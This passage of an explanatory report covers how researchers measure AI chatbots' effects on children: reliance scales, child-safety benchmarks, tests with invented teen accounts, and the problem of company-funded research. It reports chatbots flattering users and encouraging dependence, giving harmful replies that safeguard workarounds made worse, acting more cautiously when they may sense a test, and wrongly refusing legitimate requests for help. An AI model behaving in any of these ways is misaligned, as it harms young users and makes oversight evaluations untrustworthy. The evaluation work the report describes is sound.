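The ordinary chatbot helped pupils finish exercises but apparently kept them from learning how to do the work themselves. The tutor version avoided most of that harm but didn't improve exam results. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which teenagers rate their own learning. The trial took place in one school in 2023, with a model that is now old. Newer tutors, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, may do better, and researchers could test them with the same design.

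Trials are harder to run on emotional harm. No ethics committee should let researchers assign 13-year-olds to a companion chatbot that encourages dependence. Researchers could instead offer half of a group of willing families help setting time limits, or have a company show break reminders to a random half of its teenage users. These trials would measure the effects of the limits or reminders but reveal less about the effects of chatbots in general. A trial of a few months could also miss effects that take years to develop.

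### Building a scale for emotional reliance

All of these methods need a good way to measure the outcome. One already exists for exam results, but to measure emotional reliance on a chatbot, researchers would have to agree on a scale, a set of questions whose answers add up to a score. The review that covers the Chinese study also includes a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, in which 33% had addictive patterns of use. According to the review, results vary between studies because the criteria, populations and questionnaires differ. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the gap between 17% and 33% is real.

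Researchers first need to define what they are measuring, and teenagers' own accounts are a good place to start. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started with creative play or a wish for support, and some later described withdrawal, relapse, lost sleep and conflict with the rest of their lives. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), another analysis of Reddit discussions, describes teenagers using companions to explore their identity and rehearse relationships. People who post about a problem are not typical, so the posts can't show how common it is, but they help researchers understand what it involves.

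Researchers could define a child as emotionally reliant on a chatbot if the child regularly needs it to cope with difficult feelings and struggles to cope in other ways. Under this definition, a boy who talks to a chatbot after a quarrel and then phones his friend is not emotionally reliant. Neither is a girl who spends four hours a day programming with one. The definition leaves out loneliness and poor sleep because these may be consequences of reliance. If a scale for measuring reliance included a question about loneliness, its scores would be linked to loneliness even if chatbots had no effect on it.

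Next, the researchers write the questions, called items. They can adapt some from older scales, as *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* did with scales for internet and smartphone use. Its eight items range from loss of control and compulsive checking to academic avoidance and emotional dependence. That range may suit a study of problematic use in general, but a student who can't write an essay without AI could get the same total score as one who can't go an evening without using it.

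A team working on emotional reliance alone might write 20 items and expect to drop more than half. First drafts often have faults like these:

| First draft | Fault | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "I am addicted to my chatbot." | Asks children to diagnose themselves, and many use "addicted" loosely | "In the past 30 days, how often did you feel you needed a chatbot to calm down?" |
| "I talk to a chatbot when I'm sad because I have no friends." | Combines two statements, and one is about loneliness | "When you felt sad, how often did you go to a chatbot before going to a person?" |
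| "I use a chatbot every day." | Measures use, which could all be homework | "When you felt bad and couldn't use a chatbot, how hard was it to feel better?" |

The researchers then interview children about the draft, asking them to read each item aloud and say what they think it means. A ten-year-old might assume that "chatbot" includes the voice assistant in the kitchen, or connect "calm down" with being noisy in class. The Chinese university team had four specialists review its items and tried them on 32 undergraduates. That was reasonable for a study of students, but it can't show whether a ten-year-old would understand the same words.

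Once several hundred children have answered, the researchers can check reliability, which means that the scale gives consistent results. A common statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*. If the items vary by similar amounts:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The Chinese university team reported an alpha of 0.91, which is high. With eight items, that corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.56. Four items with the same average correlation would give an alpha of only 0.84, so researchers can raise alpha just by adding questions. They can also raise it by asking the same question in eight slightly different ways, which would make the scale consistent but very narrow. A second check is to repeat the questionnaire after two weeks. Most children's reliance shouldn't change much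 in that time, so if their scores change a lot, the scale may be measuring a passing mood.

Validity is harder to establish. A psychologist could interview some of the children without knowing their scores and judge how much they depend on a chatbot. If the scale is valid, the high scorers should mostly be the children the psychologist is concerned about. In a diary study, high scorers should also turn to chatbots on bad days more often than low scorers do. Scores should be only loosely related to total hours of use, because otherwise the scale would add little to a record of time spent.

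Young adults' answers in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) suggest that how often people use AI, and how that changes over time, are better signs of dependence than the length of a single session. A team that tested its scale against session length might therefore reject a good scale. Researchers have also begun testing questionnaires on minors, as in the *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* with Chinese school students. That scale measures problematic use in general, so good results for it wouldn't automatically apply to emotional reliance.

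The items also have to mean the same thing to different groups. Agreeing with "I tell a chatbot things I don't tell my parents" might be a warning sign in a nine-year-old, but most 16-year-olds keep things from their parents. With this item in the scale, older teenagers would score higher than younger children who relied on chatbots just as much. To find such items, researchers compare children from different age groups who have the same overall level of reliance. If one group agrees with an item much more often, the researchers rewrite or remove it.

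They repeat this comparison across languages. First, one translator puts the items into French, for instance, and another translates them back without seeing the original. Even a perfect translation can fail if children in one country are more reluctant to admit sadness than children in another.

The last step is to set a threshold if governments or clinicians need one. Choosing the score that agrees best with the psychologists' interviews is better than labeling the top 10% of scores "high", as researchers sometimes do, because that method makes 10% of children reliant by definition. A threshold based on the interviews will still misclassify some children.

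Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 children are emotionally reliant, and that the scale correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of the other children. It will label 450 of the reliant children and 950 of the other 9,500 as reliant. The researchers would report 14% instead of the true 5%, and about two thirds of the children they counted as reliant would not be. If they know the scale's error rates, they can correct the overall percentage, but they still can't tell from the score alone which of the 1,400 children need help.

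## Testing how AI systems behave with young users

To learn how a chatbot responds to children, researchers send it the kinds of messages a child might write and grade the replies. A questionnaire can show that a child relies on a chatbot, but not how the chatbot replied. Testing the chatbot directly is also much quicker than following children for years, and it exposes no real child to a bad answer.

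### How a child-safety benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, with scoring rules, for comparing AI systems. One example is KORA, an open-source benchmark for ages 7 to 17 with a fully published procedure.

The designers begin by listing the risks. KORA has 25, in categories such as online safety and educational integrity. Each risk needs a definition, or graders will apply their own. According to *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an earlier benchmark, Safe-Child-LLM, published only category names for risks such as self-harm and substance use. One grader might count a pupil's question about alcohol for a biology lesson as "substance use", and another might not. The list also depends on the country. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) covers fan culture, views on national identity and fraud in school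 applications, which an American team might not think of.

To create its prompts, KORA combines each risk with three age groups and ten motives a child might have, which gives 750 combinations. A language model turns these into scenarios. Age matters because a good answer to a 16-year-old's question about dieting could be a bad one for an eight-year-old.

The researchers then run the model under test. In KORA, a second model plays the child and sends three messages, replying to what the tested model writes. The researchers can run this conversation with or without a system prompt that gives the child's age range. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

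A third model, the judge, grades each conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary. People could grade more carefully, but testing 32 models on 800 scenarios each would give them 25,600 conversations to read. The grading rules also need care. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), which tests entertainment recommendations for teenagers, separates replies that refuse from those that open with a refusal but then make the recommendation. A program that only searched for "I can't help with that" would count both as safe.

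A model may also give overly high scores to answers that resemble its own. The company apgard, which built a benchmark of young people's mental wellbeing on KORA's software, never uses the model being tested as the judge.

Researchers also have to check that graders agree, and simple percentages can flatter them. Suppose two graders each fail 10% of answers, and they give the same grade 90% of the time. If they had failed answers at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

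kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, a benchmark of 2,312 prompts in 23 languages, reports a kappa of up to 0.71 among five AI judges. But five judges can agree and all be wrong about children, so some comparisons should be with human experts.

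Finally, the researchers report results by age and risk. An average score could hide problems that matter to teachers, since a chatbot that never uses a slur but always does a pupil's homework could still get a respectable average.

### What the benchmarks have found

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) began with the case of a chatbot that a middle school had given its pupils, some of whom misused it. The researchers, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested whether six models refused unsuitable requests and found that results differed greatly by model and by system prompt. Three months later, *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) tested eight model families, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, separately for children aged 7 to 12 and for teenagers, and found serious failures. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the scores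 are mainly of historical interest.

KORA's first large set of results came out in spring 2026. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Anthropic's models had a median score of 75%, OpenAI's 55% and Mistral's 13%. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart, so a parent would learn very little about an app's safety from knowing only that it used an OpenAI model.

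The models did best on bias and hate, which companies have worked on for years. They scored 28% on handling mental health, 27% on avoiding unhealthy attachment and 14% on "cognitive atrophy", the risk that a child stops thinking for herself.

Telling the models the child's age raised their scores by 26 points on average. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) found the same pattern with a benchmark for ages 7 to 11. Hints that the user was a child improved scores by 9% to 47%, and stating the age improved them by a further 10% to 30%. The models can evidently give more suitable answers than they do by default. This makes age prediction more important, because a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult won't get those better answers.

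*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed recent test of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health conversations. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and helped to develop 22 safety criteria. An AI playing a teenager then held 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. At certain points the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager might agree to talk to a parent in one copy and decline in the other. Because the copies were identical up to that point, they could see how much the teenager's reaction changed the chatbot's behaviour.

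The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without a special prompt and 24.9% with a prompt based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%. With the prompt, failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, and there were about nine versions on average, so these figures don't mean that 43% of conversations went wrong. In the matched conversations about offers of help, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when the teenager accepted and 23.7% when she declined. The stricter count is defensible for safety because one bad version is enough to hurt someone, but it isn't comparable with another benchmark's simple average.

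The prompt worked much better on some risks than on others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. Most of the improvement came from responses moving from failing to partly adequate, and only about 18% fully met the criterion with the prompt. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A model can fairly easily follow an instruction to avoid encouraging dependence, but it has to detect an indirect sign of suicide risk before any instruction about it can help.

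A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed the effect of pressure from the teenager. Without the prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis and on substance misuse each rose by about 12 percentage points when she pushed back against a limit.

The AI judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned whether a criterion applied. On the quality of the responses, the agreement score, called alpha, was 0.66 across only 58 cases. The usual standard for Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. The judge was also a Claude model, and Claude models were among those it graded. Large differences between chatbots are probably real, but a gap of two or three points could easily come from how the judge graded.

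| Benchmark | Published | Ages | Size | AI systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinorBench | March 2025 | Children, without separate age groups | 299 prompts | 6 models |
| Safe-Child-LLM | June 2025 | 7–12 and 13–17 | 200 prompts | 8 model families |
| KORA | 2026 | 7–9, 10–12 and 13–17 | 781 scenarios | 32 models |
| SAFE-Teen | November 2026 | 13–17 | 983 versions of 106 scenarios | 18 chatbots |

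### Tests with invented teenage accounts

Most benchmarks connect directly to a model and bypass the app a teenager would use, so they can't test sign-up, age checks or alerts to parents. Investigators test these features by opening an account as a fictional child.

The best-known example is *Fake friend* (2025) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH created ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one each for mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. It gave ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts for each of them and recorded the conversations. According to Education Week (2025), 638 of the test's 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful. Almost half of the harmful responses led to a follow-up message that encouraged further harmful behaviour.

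The 1,200 responses came from 60 prompts, an average of 20 responses per prompt, so the percentage depends heavily on which prompts the group chose. The group chose them to look for dangerous answers, so the result doesn't measure how often a typical teenager would get one. Even so, the percentage should have been close to zero for prompts like these.

OpenAI acknowledged the report and said it was working on recognising emotional distress better, but did not directly address the findings, according to MarketBeat.

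CCDH tested ChatGPT again in 2026, after OpenAI introduced its new protections for teenagers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the share of harmful responses as 41%, or 82% when the researchers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. The article doesn't give the number of responses or the version of ChatGPT tested. The drop from 53% to 41% could reflect a safer product or just different prompts. CCDH also says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is a participant in the dispute as well as a tester.

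The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media launched in May 2026, tested the same product separately. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch of the teenage version. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, as OpenAI had promised, but some other protections got worse with the new version.

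The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, but no alert arrived. CCDH likewise reported that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. This finding is more convincing than either group's overall verdict because the two groups used different methods and got nearly the same result. OpenAI's staff review a case before they alert a parent, so either the software missed the messages or the reviewers thought them less serious than the testers did, and the results don't show which.

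Investigators have used invented accounts on other products too. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) covers more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for ages 11 and 15, in which Google's AI Mode completed whole homework assignments. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN posed as 13-year-olds on ten chatbots, and eight helped with planning violence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. CCDH also used an invented girl's account to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content through its European form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, a problem that no benchmark of model answers would have found.

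KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* combined the two approaches. An AI playing a child held 1,144 conversations through 11 real apps, and 47% of the conversations got a failing grade. One app gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. The ranking of apps on any single risk is not very reliable, because each app had only four conversations per risk and one bad conversation raises the failure rate by 25 percentage points.

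### Flattery across eleven models

KORA found that the safest apps were those that flattered children least. The strongest evidence on how flattery affects users comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues. They asked eleven leading models for personal advice and compared the replies with ones people had written. The models approved of the user's behaviour about 50% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's readers had decided that the writer was, the models still sided with the writer about half the time.

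The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. Some people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a more balanced reply. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattery became surer that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to.

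The participants were adults, so the study doesn't establish the effect on minors. A 14-year-old who has just fallen out with her best friend may have less experience to weigh against a chatbot's approval, but this is untested. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a short exchange and didn't follow them to see whether their friendships suffered.

### What these tests can miss

Most test conversations are short. KORA's usually have three messages from the child, and SAFE-Teen's have at most 20. Arif and colleagues found that answer quality could fall by almost a full point on a five-point scale over several turns. OpenAI has admitted that safeguards can weaken further over hundreds of messages.

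Some harms happen outside a child's conversations with an AI system. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. The harms occurred more often alongside misuse, weak oversight or unsuitable deployment than alongside a defect in the model. In one Spanish case, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so testing how it treats young users would not have protected them. The collection includes only incidents reported by journalists, courts and regulators, so it probably leaves out less visible problems, such as a child slowly losing confidence in her own writing.

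Simulated young users, whether scripted or played by an AI, may also imitate real children poorly. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) compared their simulated children with recordings of real children's speech. This is a useful check, but children don't necessarily type to a chatbot the way they talk to an adult. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers rated it. Warning signs are easier to spot in a simulated teenager who writes clear, complete sentences than in a real one who types "idk whatever" and stops replying for two days.

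Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A conversation in which a user with no history brings up a single serious risk within three messages looks unlike ordinary use, and a model may respond more cautiously to it. Testers can make detection less likely by mixing in homework questions and small talk, but the conversations then take longer and cost more.

Results also go out of date. In KORA's tests, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than the older GPT-5.2, so an update doesn't necessarily make a product safer. A company can also change an app's filters or system prompt without releasing a new model. A score is therefore useful only if it comes with the test date and the version tested.

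### When refusing is the wrong answer

MinorBench gives chatbots higher scores for refusing requests, which makes sense for requests that a chatbot should never answer for a child. But a chatbot that refused every message would get a perfect score on such a test and be useless to a child who needed help.

Suppose teenagers send a chatbot 1,000 messages about self-harm. In 200 they ask for dangerous information, and in the other 800 they ask for something legitimate, such as how to support a friend or what to say to a doctor. The chatbot's filter blocks 80% of the dangerous requests and mistakenly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. The chatbot therefore gives 40 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 40 legitimate requests.

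The company then makes the filter stricter, so that it blocks 95% of the dangerous requests but also 20% of the legitimate ones. Harmful answers fall from 40 to 10, while wrongful refusals rise from 40 to 160. A benchmark made up only of dangerous requests would show the share blocked rising from 80% to 95%, but it wouldn't count the 120 additional teenagers who were wrongly refused help.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends partly on how common dangerous requests are. In this example, the stricter filter adds four wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages were dangerous, it would prevent three harmful answers and add 147 wrongful refusals, or 49 for each harmful answer prevented. Only the company knows the real proportion, which is one reason KORA's makers have asked AI companies to share anonymised usage data.

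*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order.

Testers can score AI models on both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that does this, although it isn't specific to children. SAFE-Teen goes further by counting a missed chance to help as a failure.

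Companies can also improve the refusals. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes refusals as conversational dead ends for teenagers and proposes a system that rewrites unsafe answers and bare refusals into suitable guidance. A teenager whose request is wrongly refused might then at least get a sympathetic question and the name of someone to call. The rewritten answer could still be wrong, so it would need the same testing as any other.

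### Who could test independently

On 23 September 2026, UNICEF, with the UN human rights office and the organisation Humane Intelligence, hosted a meeting in New York on independent AI evaluation. UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026) reports that the event also launched an Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. Lily Caprani, UNICEF's head of global advocacy, wanted evaluators to ask whether children are "actually learning and flourishing" as well as whether they are safe. Almost all of the tests above check only for harm.

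Henrietta Ridley, who leads UNICEF's work on AI, said at the meeting that evaluators must allow for differences in children's age, language, culture and circumstances. Arif and colleagues had already found that safety varied between languages and countries. Most of the teenagers invented for tests so far have been English speakers, so good results with them are weak evidence that a system is safe for a child who writes in Swahili.

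Companies have little reason to do this work thoroughly themselves. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes a July workshop with representatives of 14 businesses. Some participants said that testing before release takes time, delays the launch and can create legal risk, since a company that finds a problem then has a record that it knew. They suggested a credible label or certificate as a reward for testing, which would be similar to pre-certification, but voluntary and less strict. They were also unsure whether children should take part in testing, and mentioned carers or synthetic data as alternatives.

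Universities, campaign groups and specialist companies already run tests, and each has drawbacks. A university team may stop testing once it has published its paper. A campaign group may choose prompts that support its case. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, although it says it has full control over its results. A public body could repeat the same test for years and, if the law allowed it, require companies to provide test accounts, but it would probably be slower to add tests for new risks.

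Testers have to decide how much to publish. KORA's scenarios are public, so anyone can check them, but a company can also train its model to do well on those scenarios. Mock and colleagues published their method but withheld the full scenarios because some involve suicide or abuse. An international tester could similarly publish its risk definitions, scoring rules and a few harmless examples, while keeping a private set of prompts that it regularly replaces. Other researchers could inspect the private set under a confidentiality agreement, and companies would learn their scores without seeing the prompts in advance.

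## Company money and independent research

The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for minors despite support from OpenAI's non-profit arm, so funders don't always get a friendly verdict. But the usual objection to company funding is about the decisions made before and after the verdict. It has four premises:

- OpenAI has a financial stake in what the research network finds.
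- A funder can influence which questions researchers ask, which data they get, who receives a second grant and which results reach the public.
- The funder can do all this without changing a single conclusion.
- Researchers who depend on a funder may adapt to its preferences without any request from it.

If the premises are true, the evidence as a whole could lean in OpenAI's favour even if every paper from the network is honest.

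OpenAI clearly had a stake in the research. When it made the pledge, nine states were suing it over the safety of young users, and the EU was preparing a law that could restrict its chatbot.

The choice of questions matters because a network with little money can't study everything. Suppose it can afford one new tool, to measure either how well pupils learn algebra with a chatbot or how hard they find it to stop talking to one. Scientists could defend either choice, but the second is much more likely to produce a finding that hurts OpenAI. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical essay on the company's separate $5 million programme, similarly argues that asking which design features help teenagers is legitimate but doesn't threaten the product as much as asking whether such a chatbot can be safe for a 15-year-old at all.

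Payment in kind can also influence what researchers study. For a set of policy research grants, OpenAI offered $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its own models. A team with free access to one company's models will probably study those models.

OpenAI's control over data is even stronger, because only the company has the full record of what teenagers write to ChatGPT and how ChatGPT responds. It can prevent a study that needs this record by refusing to share it.

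A company can bias a whole field through its choice of which grants to renew. Suppose it funds 20 teams, and half of them get results it likes. If it renews eight of those ten grants but only four of the other ten, two thirds of the teams still funded will be ones whose results it liked, even though nobody has altered any paper.

The claim that researchers adapt to their funder is the hardest to prove, because someone who words a proposal to please a company may not realize they are doing it. But if these influences are strong, their combined effect should be visible in a field where companies have paid for research for decades.

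### Evidence from medicine

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The reviewers combined the results into risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means an outcome was equally common in both groups, and 1.27 means it was 27% more common in the company-sponsored studies.

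| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

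If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion.

The reviewers also compared the studies' methods and found no difference on most standard measures. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who carefully checked each study's methods would therefore probably miss the bias. It could come from choices that look reasonable, such as comparing a new drug with a placebo instead of its best competitor.

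Lisa Bero of the University of Sydney, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That seems too strong, because the reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would give them more good results without any bias. But that can't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results.

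This last finding matters for the pledge because research teams can control their conclusions, as OpenAI promises they will, and still describe mixed results too favorably.

The effect may not be the same size in research on chatbots. Cochrane's figures include trials that drug companies ran themselves, while OpenAI is offering money to outside teams. OpenAI's influence could therefore be weaker, or it could be stronger if the company also controls the data.

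### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

The closest precedent in technology is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 academics, who worked with researchers at Meta, the platforms' owner. Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money for themselves, which Tucker called "crucial to our independence" (Wagner 2020).

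The academics chose the questions and study designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

In three experiments, the team changed consenting users' feeds for three months. Some users saw the newest posts first, some saw no reshared posts, and others saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The changes had large effects on what appeared in the feeds. Removing reshared posts, for example, cut the share of political news by more than half. But none of the three changes noticeably affected political attitudes.

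The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He watched 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team, and talked to outside experts and research funders. In the journal *Science* in 2023, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for other projects. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

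Meta limited the academics' questions by letting them adjust existing features but not invent new ones to test. It also kept the raw data on individual users, so the academics could check the code and watch Meta's staff run an analysis but could not work on that data on their own computers. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Michael Wagner thought this might have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and volunteer nothing.

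The order of publication may have helped Meta too. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects, and the academics agreed. The first headlines largely cleared Facebook of blame. The order also had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and editors at top journals like them.

Finally, Meta was free to describe the results as it liked. Its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented the papers as more evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected, and Michael Wagner agreed, pointing out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes him in support of the company's account and credits the academics with "full operational and intellectual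 independence".

Refusing pay protected these academics, but he doubted that researchers everywhere could afford to do the same. The academics had used their universities' money to hire assistants and a public relations firm. Few teams in Kenya or El Salvador, both members of the Coalition, could do that, so someone has to pay them if they are to take part in the research network.

### The dispute over Facebook's feed

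In 2024 another group of researchers found a problem that the safeguards had missed. The experiment with newest-first feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and compared them with Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm puts in order. During those three months Meta made 63 temporary changes to the usual feed, mainly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The published paper does not report them, according to Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

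The paper found that the usual feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset, covering the year around the election, and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources dropped by about 24% in a period overlapping with the experiment. The emergency changes may therefore explain part of the usual feed's advantage.

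As a rough estimate, suppose the newest-first feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the usual feed 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the usual feed's number by 24%, it would have contained about 78 without them (59 / 0.76). That is 22% fewer than the newest-first feed, instead of 41% fewer. The true figure could be quite different, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the dates don't match exactly.

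The academics had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. Their finding on political attitudes may still hold, since the dispute is mainly about what people saw. But a reader of the original paper could easily have thought that Facebook's usual algorithm protected people from misinformation better than it did.

The academics had registered their plan before the experiment started, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its product. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta changed its algorithm because of the study, and the election was an obvious alternative reason.

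The same thing could easily happen in a study of ChatGPT. If teenagers became less dependent on it between March and June, researchers would need a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its filters to find out why.

Bagchi and colleagues could check the Facebook study only because Meta had already shared a dataset with outside researchers. Meta had no part in their work, but when they published, Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022.

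### The replies to the objection

Defenders of company funding can reply that a company should pay to find out what its products do to children. OpenAI accepted in June that companies have a responsibility to build in safeguards, and taxpayers have no obvious reason to pay to check them.

This is a good argument for taking OpenAI's money, but not for letting OpenAI decide how researchers spend it. Britain separated funding from control in gambling research in April 2025, when it replaced the industry's voluntary donations with a compulsory levy. A fifth of the levy is for research, and a public research funder distributes that share. A similar levy on chatbot companies would make them fund research without letting them decide how the money is spent.

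In July, Leanda Barrington-Leach, who runs 5Rights Foundation, argued that the market rewards companies for speed, engagement and collecting data instead of safety, according to the foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*. She was talking about product safety rather than research grants, but if she is right, a grant does little to change those incentives, and a compulsory charge linked to a product's risks might do more.

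Another reply is that public money is too slow. A research council can easily take a year to choose a project, and by then the chatbot in the proposal may no longer exist. Speed is also a concern at the Tech Coalition Safe Online Research Fund, which the grant-maker Safe Online runs with an alliance of technology companies to pay for research on the sexual exploitation of children online. According to Safe Online, participants at the fund's 2026 meeting said that industry often works to deadlines that outside research cannot meet.

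Speed is an advantage when children are already using the product. It also gives the first funder a lasting influence, because later researchers tend to reuse an existing questionnaire to compare their results with older ones. If the network's first questionnaire left out compulsive use, other studies could leave it out for years.

The best reply is that safeguards can keep a funder away from the findings. The election studies partly support this. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, the academics objected and the company waited. Its executives were also not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. OpenAI has said it wants independent researchers to "challenge assumptions—including ours". Even a company that means this can be a poor choice to pick the researchers.

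Recipients of OpenAI's money have been more positive. In OpenAI's announcement of its youth safety grants for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Natascha Gerlach of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, welcomed the chance to do more research on AI-based age checks. Her organisation apparently received one of the grants, so her approval is better evidence that the money is useful than that the research will be independent.

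One researcher with a grant from the Safe Online fund said that studies of how common a problem is on a platform are more credible when they come from outside the industry. SmarterArticles criticises OpenAI's $5 million programme but finds no evidence of bad faith. It compares the programme to corporate philanthropy and says it lacks the defences that research funders have built over decades.

Most of this criticism is about earlier grants or other companies. There has been little public comment on the $2 million pledge itself. EconoTimes mostly restated OpenAI's announcement and quoted no outside critics or supporters.

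### What the Charter's promises cover

OpenAI reports that the Charter makes two promises, one on control over conclusions and one on publication of all findings. These promises guard against some ways of influencing research much better than others.

| Way to influence the research | Relevant promise | What could still happen |
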